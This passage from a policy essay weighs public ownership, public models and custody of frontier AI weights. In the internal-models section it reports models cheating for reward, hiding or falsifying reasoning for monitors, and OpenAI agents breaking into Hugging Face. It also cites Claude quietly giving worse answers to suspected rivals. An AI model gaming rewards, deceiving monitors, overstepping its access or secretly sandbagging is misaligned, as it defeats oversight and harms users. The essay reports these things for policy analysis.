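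The size of the payment probably matters a lot. Six dollars a year would not stop anyone from criticising the industry, but a payment that covered the rent might make voters reluctant to slow it down. Tech Policy Press objects that OpenAI's fund would link social programmes to the success of AI companies. Paying benefits from general taxes would make them less dependent on one industry.

### Constitutional limits on a tax in shares

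Congress has broad power to tax, but requiring companies to pay a tax in their own shares would be unusual, and opponents would probably call it a taking of property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. They argue that the Court's reasoning, which treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, also covers shares. The precedent supports payment in kind, but Maryland took only a tenth of the shells, and shares, unlike shells, can carry voting rights in the company being taxed.

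The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a tax on companies concentrated in California and Washington state. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity to avoid this rule, and the Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911). But that tax depended on a company's income, while Sanders's would take half of a company even if it had never made a profit, so opponents could argue that it is a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies but declined to decide whether Congress may tax people's holdings or wealth without dividing the tax among the states.

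A cash tax on profits would avoid most of these disputes. It could provide the same income over time, but not the votes.

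## Models built and owned by the public

Governments can also pay for models of their own instead of taking property or shares from AI companies. This would avoid disputes over takings and share taxes, but taxpayers would bear the cost. Switzerland, Singapore and the European Union already fund such models. Anyone can download them, but they are well behind the frontier.

### Why publishing weights is not enough

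Supporters call this approach public AI. In a position paper subtitled *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan and colleagues argue that governments should pay for running and maintaining open models as well as for training them. Open-source software spread partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could run it, change it and pass it on. But just loading a model with a trillion weights requires at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost about $438,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips and compressed weights reduce that cost, but it is still more than the price of a laptop.

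Public models face obstacles besides funding. Developers often keep their post-training data private. Copies of an open model run on many unconnected servers, so nobody collects users' feedback in one place. Companies can also stop publishing weights. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's Llama models, and note that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its Qwen Code tool in April 2026.

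Advocates of public models want public money for every stage of a model's lifecycle and access for people outside the large companies. Under their proposals, universities, national laboratories, utilities or non-profits that answer to the public would host the models, and private companies would make commitments on openness and safety. They respond to the objection that regulation would be cheaper by arguing that regulation can stop harmful conduct but doesn't give anyone a model to use.

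Download figures show how hard it is to attract users. In January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads, while the similar-sized OLMo 3 7B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had about 170,000. But CLAP, a model that links sounds to text, had 14 million. The non-profit LAION built it with the help of public supercomputers. Public money can therefore produce a popular model, at least in a field where large companies have not released better models.

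### A fully open model near the frontier

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets the more specific goal of ensuring that the world always has at least one fully open model near the frontier, which it calls a "capstone model". A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so DeepSeek's models would not qualify. The model's openness would matter more than which country built it.

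The white paper also gives the main argument against a capstone. Training a large model is extremely expensive, and new commercial models soon make it obsolete, so governments would struggle to justify competing directly with commercial labs. Sieker and colleagues therefore also recommend smaller specialised models, public computing, better datasets and investment in staff. This is a sensible hedge, but somebody would still have to pay for a large new training run every year or so to keep a capstone near the frontier.

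They also rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness" by who can use them, what public purposes they serve and who controls them. PyTorch, a programming library that Meta released, is on the lowest level. OLMo is on the fifth level, one below the top, because it relied on Google's computers. Spain's Alia, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center built with public data and machines, is on the top level. The gradient doesn't measure a model's abilities, so a government's model could reach the top level even if few people want to use it.

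### CERN, computing centres and satellite navigation

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states. They pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results public and rules out military work. Pooling money this way suits frontier AI, because few countries would pay for a large training run alone, and every member could have a copy of the weights.

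CERN's slow pace suits AI less well. Physicists began discussing the Large Hadron Collider in the early 1980s, and it started up in 2008. The long wait did little harm because nobody sells particle discoveries, but a model planned that slowly would be obsolete before training began. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) doubt that a "CERN for AI" could compete with the leading labs, because research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products and little access to capital. A duty to publish like CERN's would also be dangerous if the model could help with cyberattacks.

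National computing centres divide time on public supercomputers among researchers, usually after experts review their proposals. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, does the same for AI and also offers data and models from companies. Expert review works well for supporting many small projects, including safety research that companies neglect, and lets reviewers reject dangerous ones. But it is poorly suited to serving the public, because no committee can review every question a hospital sends to a model. Dividing a machine among hundreds of projects also leaves less computing time for a single large training run.

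Satellite navigation is the best precedent for free public use. The US military runs GPS, and anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal for free. The same satellites can serve one person or a billion, because receivers only pick up a broadcast signal. A model has to compute every answer. If nine million people in Switzerland each used 10,000 tokens a day, at a running cost of $2 per million tokens, the bill would be about $66 million a year. If they switched to agents that used 100 times as many tokens, it would be $6.6 billion. A free public model would therefore need limits on use.

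| | CERN | Computing centres and NAIRR | Satellite navigation | Public frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits directly | Physicists, then anyone who reads the results | Researchers with approved projects | Anyone with a receiver | Anyone, if it is open and someone pays to run it |
| Commercial rivals | None | Cloud companies | Few | Several, with far more money |
| Useful life | Decades | About five years | Ten years or more per satellite | One or two years |
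| Cost of more use | Almost none | A larger machine or longer queues | None | Computing for every answer |
| Dangerous uses | Few | Reviewers can refuse them | Guiding weapons, though the operator can jam the signal locally | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, with no recall after publication |

A government could keep more control by offering its model only as a service. It could then refuse dangerous requests, but users would depend on the government as they now depend on companies.

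### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the largest fully open models that a public programme has trained. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data non-English.

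Their data rules are much stricter than those of most developers. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had barred AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies of those sites made years earlier. To keep the model from learning passages word for word, they used a method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens when calculating the error. In their tests, it prevented the model from reciting texts it had seen 128 times in training.

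The main training run for the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to $12 million, excluding earlier experiments and the salaries of more than 100 scientists. The electricity alone cost more than a million francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. A critic quoted in SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* puts the cost at ten million francs and calls the result "a modern art performance". Even several times $12 million would be small for a large model. The run took 6.7 septillion calculations, and training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 140 times as many.

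Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Apertus is weakest in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

The strict data rules may explain part of this gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data and so reduces a model's abilities. But in EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, the project's leaders report that respecting website owners' refusals made virtually no difference on everyday tasks and general knowledge. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because fully open OLMo models with 32 billion weights scored 80–86% on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test, while published scores for the larger Apertus are 65–68%. However, those OLMo models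 reason before answering, which the original Apertus could not do.

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to process images and sound. It plans to release version 2.0 in 2027. Project co-leader Imanol Schlag says in the announcement by ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### Who uses Apertus

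People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. The project's community manager told Ibrahim about at least 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including personal files from its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own machines to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament.

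A less encouraging example is ZüriCityGPT, which the digital agency Liip runs to answer residents' questions about Zurich. According to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, the main version uses OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna, while Apertus runs a separate open-source version. For a city information service, faithfulness to the sources matters more than access to the training data. Liip told Ibrahim that Apertus 1.5 was more useful than its predecessor but still lagged in keeping its answers faithful.

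The computing time set aside for running Apertus supports Tan and colleagues' point about published weights. Public AI, a non-profit that offers the model worldwide, had set aside 115,000 chip-hours for it at launch, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That is enough to run about 13 chips for a year, and about 2% of what the main training run used. CSCS has since added a service for Swiss academics. If a public programme spends nearly all its computing time on training, most people will never try the model.

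### Other European and Asian programmes

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has a budget of €37.4 million over three years and more than 10 million chip-hours on European supercomputers. On December 3, 2026, it released its first official model, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026). The model has 9 billion weights and covers 36 languages, though about 80% of its training text is English (OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*). For now, it can only continue text, but a version that can hold a conversation should follow within weeks.

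Training Prelude took roughly 0.55 septillion calculations, assuming six per weight per token. That is about one-twelfth of what Apertus took and less than a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Prelude's design closely follows that of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Copying a good published design is sensible, but it shows how much a public project can depend on companies even when it uses its own computers and data.

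Singapore mostly adapts existing models instead of training large ones from scratch. Its SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus and other open models to Southeast Asian languages. This costs much less, but the project depends on others to keep publishing good models. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained its own fully open model with 172 billion weights, which it released in December 2024.

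South Korea funds companies to build models. In 2025 it chose five company-led teams to compete for public computing power, and it eliminated two in January 2026. Commercial teams may move faster, but the companies own the models they build. None of these programmes has produced a model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The strongest open models come from companies, mostly in China.

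### An Airbus for AI

Tan, Jackson and colleagues blame much of this on countries working separately. A country that spends $30 million on a model or $500 million on a data centre cannot compete with the leading labs, and several countries often pay for similar work. They propose that "middle powers" such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain combine their efforts in one Public AI Company.

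The precedent for the proposed AI company is Airbus, which European governments set up around 1970 because their separate aircraft makers were losing to American ones. Members would share computers and staff, pretrain models together and sell access through one API. National bodies would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Companies could join as well as public laboratories, so the plan is only partly public ownership. France, for example, might take part through Mistral.

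The company would start with existing open models, because a $2 billion frontier model would be useless without customers. The proposal estimates that ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing. It recommends starting with two to four labs, avoiding permanent national quotas, and setting milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails. It also warns about projects such as Gaia-X, Europe's troubled attempt at a shared cloud system.

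The comparison with Airbus works well for pooling resources, but less well for how long a company has to succeed. Airbus took about thirty years to match Boeing's sales, and airlines still buy descendants of its A320, which entered service in 1988. An AI company could not recover the cost of a model over decades of sales. It would also have to attract users. ChatGPT had about 80% of the consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. Governments could guarantee some demand by using the company's models themselves, but their offices would be stuck with worse models if the company fell behind.

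### A research commons

Some proposals would provide shared research infrastructure instead of a rival to ChatGPT. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project, runs open models on shared computers and lets researchers examine and change the models' internal calculations. A university can study a large model this way without buying the chips to run it. The approach works only for models with open weights, so researchers can't use it to study Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

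Sieker and colleagues also propose public data commons, in which trusted institutions would look after collections of text or speech and the communities concerned would help decide who may use them and for what. Some collections would be open to all, and others would require permission. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, for example, curates Māori language data to protect it from exploitation. Good data stays useful much longer than a set of weights, and a public institution does not have to match OpenAI's spending to collect it.

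The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used the name "CERN for AI" for a much larger project, a European laboratory that would try to reach the frontier itself. It estimated that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, roughly eight times CERN's budget.

### What public budgets can buy

CERN's members contribute about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.6 billion. In 2023, the task force that designed NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, though the pilot has been much smaller. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, can use more than 20 million chip-hours a year, according to EPFL. At $2 an hour, that is worth more than $40 million. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing, based on its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

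| Public programme | Yearly amount | Time in which Anthropic spends as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | $1.6 billion | 15 days |
| NAIRR, as proposed in 2023 | $433 million | 4 days |
| Swiss AI Initiative, computing only | $40 million | 9 hours |

The $433 million planned for NAIRR would have matched a leading lab's computing budget in 2023, when Anthropic spent that amount on computing. Three years later, it would cover four days of such a lab's computing.

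This comparison exaggerates what a public lab needs, because much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, who pay for it. A lab that only trained and published models could spend far less, especially if it followed the frontier at a distance. Suppose that the final run for a frontier model costs $1 billion, that the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months, and that final runs account for a fifth of a lab's research computing. A public lab that released one model a year would then need:

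| Distance behind the frontier | Final run | All research computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $350 million | $1.8 billion |
| 2 years | $125 million | $630 million |
| 3 years | $44 million | $220 million |

A public lab with a budget like CERN's would therefore stay a little over a year behind the frontier, not counting salaries. If frontier training runs cost $2 billion, it would be another eight months behind.

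These estimates may be too pessimistic. By the same formula, a $12 million run should have left Apertus more than four years behind the frontier, but it was two years behind. Chinese companies also stay within several months of the frontier while spending much less than OpenAI, though they can take more legal risks than a public laboratory can. Tan, Jackson and colleagues say national labs struggle partly because they are bureaucratic, cautious about copyright and short of staff who can turn research into products.

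Public money might have funded OpenAI. Sam Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had sought government funding before it became a profit-seeking company and found no interest. He added that if the country worked better, "this would be a public sector project".

### Whether a follower is good enough

Many public tasks don't require the best model. Ticino's translators need accuracy in Switzerland's languages and control over personal files, and a two-year-old model can provide both. A school or archive may care more about knowing what a model was trained on than about having the highest test scores. But a model that trails the best ones may poorly serve people who have difficult medical questions or who must protect software against attackers using newer models.

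A public model could also limit what companies charge. Suppose that a hospital values answers from Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, at $8 per million tokens and answers from a public model at $5, and that the public model costs $2. The hospital gains $3 per million tokens by using the public model, so it won't pay more than $5 for Juniper. In general,

highest price for Juniper = price of public model + (value of Juniper − value of public model)

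as long as the public model is worth at least its price. For a task at which the public model fails, its price has no effect on Juniper's, so a laggard would reduce the price of routine work only.

Companies' open models already limit prices in the same way, so a worse public model adds little. Its main value is as insurance in case those companies stop publishing weights, because a country with a working public programme would still have the staff, data and machines to train a successor. Tan and colleagues emphasise this kind of security because companies can withdraw the access people have today. But weights that are already published remain available after a company changes its policy, so the country would have time to respond.

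Critics can fairly answer that insurance is wasteful if the programme never produces anything useful. Even Tan, Jackson and colleagues, who support public AI, describe publicly funded models "that are not actually being used". Public models also take computing resources that other research could use. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and its community manager admits that people disagree about how to allocate them. Tan and colleagues point to GPS and the Hubble telescope as successful public projects, though neither had to replace its main product every year. They also suggest redirecting money that governments already spend on AI.

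A country with tens of millions of dollars a year to spend will probably help more people by adapting and running good open models than by training a large one from scratch. Ticino could have translated its documents with an adapted version of another open model. Training from scratch is easier to justify when no existing model covers a country's languages or when users need to know what the training data contained. Staying within a year of the frontier would require several countries to commit billions of dollars for many years, and they should decide in advance what level of use would justify continuing.

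## Who can safely hold the weights

Anyone can download the weights of Apertus, but this does little harm because the model is well behind the frontier. A public body that owned a model as strong as Claude Mythos 5.2 would face a harder choice between publishing the weights, keeping them in a government facility and leaving them on a company's servers.

### Title and custody

One party can hold legal title to the weights while another has custody, or physical control, of the file. From 1954 American companies could own nuclear reactors, but until 1964 the government kept title to the enriched uranium inside and leased it to them. The government also owns the designs of American nuclear weapons on the public's behalf and lets very few people see them. Public ownership of model weights would not require publishing them either.

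A company that owns a model may have little control over its use if someone else holds the weights. The US military, for example, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's terms forbid mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot enforce these terms technically or directly see how the military uses the model. Anthropic could go to court or end the contract if the military broke the terms, but it might never learn of the breach.

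Whoever holds the weights has to deal with four dangers. People may misuse the model, for example to attack a power grid. Spies or criminals may steal the weights. The model may act outside the limits its operators set, which is a failure of containment. Control of a very capable model may also give its holder too much power over everyone else.

| Danger | A company | A state | Everyone (open release) |
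|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Can refuse or cut off customers, but may misuse the model itself | Can refuse the public, but its own agencies may misuse the model | Nobody can cut off a user |
| Theft | Foreign spies and insiders are a serious threat | Has better counter-intelligence, but is also a target | Nothing left to steal |
| Failure of containment | Can shut down the copies it controls | Can shut down the copies it controls, though secrecy may hide failures | Nobody can shut down every copy |
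| Concentration of power | Executives and founders gain power | A government that already has an army and police gains more | Lowest, though running the model still takes chips |

### What open release gives up

Nobody can recall published weights, because every downloaded copy works without the developer's help. Publication also removes most safeguards. Filters and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the file. Post-training builds a tendency to refuse dangerous requests into the weights themselves, but further training can remove it. Removing it takes far less computing than the original training, since the model already has the underlying abilities.

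The strongest recent statement for openness is the open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026. It concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace, but gives several reasons to expect openness to improve safety:

- Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses first.
- Outsiders can examine open models, while closed ones may fail in ways nobody outside can detect.
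- If a few closed models run everything, each is a single point of failure.

The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is weaker for dangerous models. Software users have good reason to install a fix because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who wants to use a model for an attack has no reason to replace a dangerous version with a safer one.

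The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to American frontier models at a much lower cost. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI signed, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI could consistently do both because the letter opposes only premature restrictions, but its support for openness is evidently limited.

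### Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike

Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website. He calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

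Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It may in computer security, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. He worries that biology is different. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He thinks tests should settle such questions before release.

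The same weights could pass a test as a service and fail it as a download, because a test for open release would have to assume that users will remove the filters and retrain the model. This might happen with Claude Fable 5.2, which differs from Mythos only in its safeguards. Amodei mentions research on modular training, which might make open models safer, but a tester would still need to check whether someone could restore the abilities left out of the model.

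He also accepts that testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese government. Otherwise a strict American test might mostly delay American models while people downloaded untested ones from elsewhere. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, which threaten it too.

American law could also make it harder to restrict the open release of weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting their open release would be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before publication. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

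Anthropic would gain commercially from rules that slowed open competitors, and David Sacks has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading labs to write the tests, but a weak objection to testing itself, which would also apply to Anthropic's models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) fairly criticizes advocates of openness for often treating it as a goal in itself before anyone knows when it is safe.

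### A research commons instead of open release

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. He proposes a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". Scientists from many institutions would get large amounts of computing power and access to the strongest models without joining a private lab. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the private labs' budgets, but he hopes that having less money would push researchers towards methods the labs overlook.

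Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors. Aviation became safer because many people could investigate crashes and challenge the manufacturers' explanations. If only a few companies can study the most dangerous models, fewer people can notice their mistakes. He also cites an Anthropic policy that let Claude give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Researchers could object only because they found out about the policy, and Anthropic then reversed it.

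A commons would still need a custodian. If hundreds of universities each had a copy of a frontier model, somebody would probably leak it. Researchers could instead send their experiments to a few secure computers, as they might with a company's closed model, and the custodian could still shut the model down. Konwinski's argument is therefore strongest for broad access to research and weakest for universal access to the weights.

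### Models that never leave the company

AI companies are considering the opposite course. More than two dozen sources told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

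The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to get the reward by cheating. The second is that this cheating is hard to catch. Developers have tried to detect it by reading the reasoning models write before they answer, but researchers say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how common this is. Both companies have nevertheless treated the problem as serious in public statements. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company.

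Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers but does much less about the other dangers. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026 OpenAI agents under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) lists the attack among the unsanctioned actions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models. The programmer antirez argues that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier lab, where staff test new models before anyone knows what they can do. On that view, open models are the least of the risks. If the main danger is that a model escapes control, better containment or a halt to training would address it better than secrecy.

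Internal use also determines who benefits. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. A company with a much stronger internal model could use it to build the next one and to compete with its customers.

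The public can still benefit from the work of a model that its developer doesn't release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read the proof. Some people Mills spoke to would extend this approach by having companies sell products for science and business while keeping the model itself in-house. But the company would then choose which problems the model worked on. A hospital might be able to buy a new drug but not be able to ask the model about its own patients.

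This would be total enclosure justified by safety, and most remedies for enclosure would not work against it. Duties to serve and time limits on secrecy would usually apply only to models that a company sells, and a public shareholding would not give anyone access to the model. Outside inspection would therefore be the most important safeguard.

OpenAI has used a less drastic approach for its Astra model. Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release but would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. This approach keeps most of a model's benefits available while a smaller group checks the dangerous abilities, but it works only if the company can reliably separate those abilities from the rest.

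### Inspectors inside the companies

A government can closely inspect something dangerous without owning it. Private companies own most American nuclear power plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each one, and they can walk around the plant and read its records.

AI companies have begun to allow something similar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise regularly, so its inspections don't depend on a public release and can cover models that the companies never release.

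In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

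Outside reviewers can disagree with the company that gives them access, and their findings can be useful without showing that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on non-public material and finds that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

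But AI companies may be able to dismiss these assessors, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The companies chose the assessors and, for the Frontier Risk Report, also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of the research group LawAI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. A law could keep the current assessors and bar the companies from dismissing them.

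Inspectors also create a security risk, because attackers can target them as well as the company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would be much worse. Letting inspectors work only on the company's own machines reduces this risk but lets the company watch what they do.

### The argument for state custody

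In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls frontier AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are honest or meant to impress investors. Either way, Ackerman thinks the public should take control, because this is a question of sovereignty and a democracy cannot let private companies decide whether to take such a risk.

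Much of this argument rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. No company may keep an atomic bomb, however carefully it guards the weapon or however much it spent on development. Voters can remove a government but not the founders of an AI company. A state that controlled every frontier lab in its territory could also slow them all down at once, whereas a single company that slows down may lose to its competitors. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

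The risk of theft is another reason for government involvement. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security against them, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable states. A company can hire good security staff, but it can't run a foreign intelligence service to find out who is planning an attack. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) therefore calls for Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. This doesn't require nationalisation, since a government can help guard weights it doesn't own.

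Weights also differ from bombs in ways that weaken the comparison. Making a bomb takes rare material that inspectors can count, but copying a two-terabyte file leaves the original in place, so counting would not reveal the copy. Hospitals and schools use frontier models every day but have no use for bombs. If the warnings are only marketing, as Ackerman suspects they may be, the public needs protection from fraud, which justifies prosecution more than seizing a laboratory.

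Ackerman wants the government to pay nothing and suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Takings Clause would make confiscation without payment very difficult. The Act is also poorly suited to confiscation, because the president's power to requisition property under it lapsed in 1953. The Act now mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and support production.

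A seizure might also fail in practice. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, assumes that a determined government could change whatever law stood in its way. But the weights it seized would soon lose their value, and it couldn't force the researchers who would make the next ones to stay. For these reasons, jhallard writes that frontier labs are "not steel foundries", whose furnaces will run for decades.

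### The argument against a government-run AI

Adam Thierer, in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes every form of public ownership, from outright seizure to small shareholdings. Thierer expects that under public ownership officials would choose which companies and methods succeed, and companies would spend their time trying to please them. Many of these objections concern ownership more than custody, since a government could guard a dangerous model without intervening in the rest of the industry.

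Custody of the weights matters for speech because people increasingly learn about the world by asking AI models, and whoever controls the models can influence what people believe. Thierer points out that the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of a war. An official who controlled a chatbot could have its answers changed without threatening anyone. Sacks similarly fears a "Central Government AI" with "totalistic power" over information and decisions. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that America could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

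If the state held a few dangerous models, people could still use others from private companies, so they would not be limited to a single official chatbot. The danger grows if the state's models are far better than everyone else's, or if secrecy prevents courts and newspapers from learning how officials use them. Amodei has a related worry about authoritarian governments, and thinks the most dangerous model may be one that nobody outside the Chinese army and security ministry ever sees.

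A democracy can divide control among parts of its government, but the division may not last. In 1948 President Truman left America's atomic bombs with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead of giving them to the military. By the end of the 1950s the military had most of them.

Governments have also failed to protect their own secrets. In 2017 unknown hackers published tools they had taken from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. AI companies are surely targets for America's adversaries already, though Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) argues that government co-ownership would make them targets. A state's main advantage is detecting and deterring foreign spies, and it would lose some of that advantage if it stored every company's weights in one place.

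### How Washington has used its powers

The US government has pressed AI companies hard without taking ownership of any weights. Under President Biden, it used the Defense Production Act to require safety test results from developers (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act much more intrusively.

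The dispute began when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

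Anthropic refused, and the government chose the first option. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes an official insisting after the ruling that the label still applied.

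This episode is the best recent evidence about state custody, and both sides can cite it. Supporters can reasonably say that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government. Opponents can answer that the restrictions became a public issue only because a private owner could refuse. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, it would not have needed a contract, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

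A second confrontation showed that the government can also take a model away from the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

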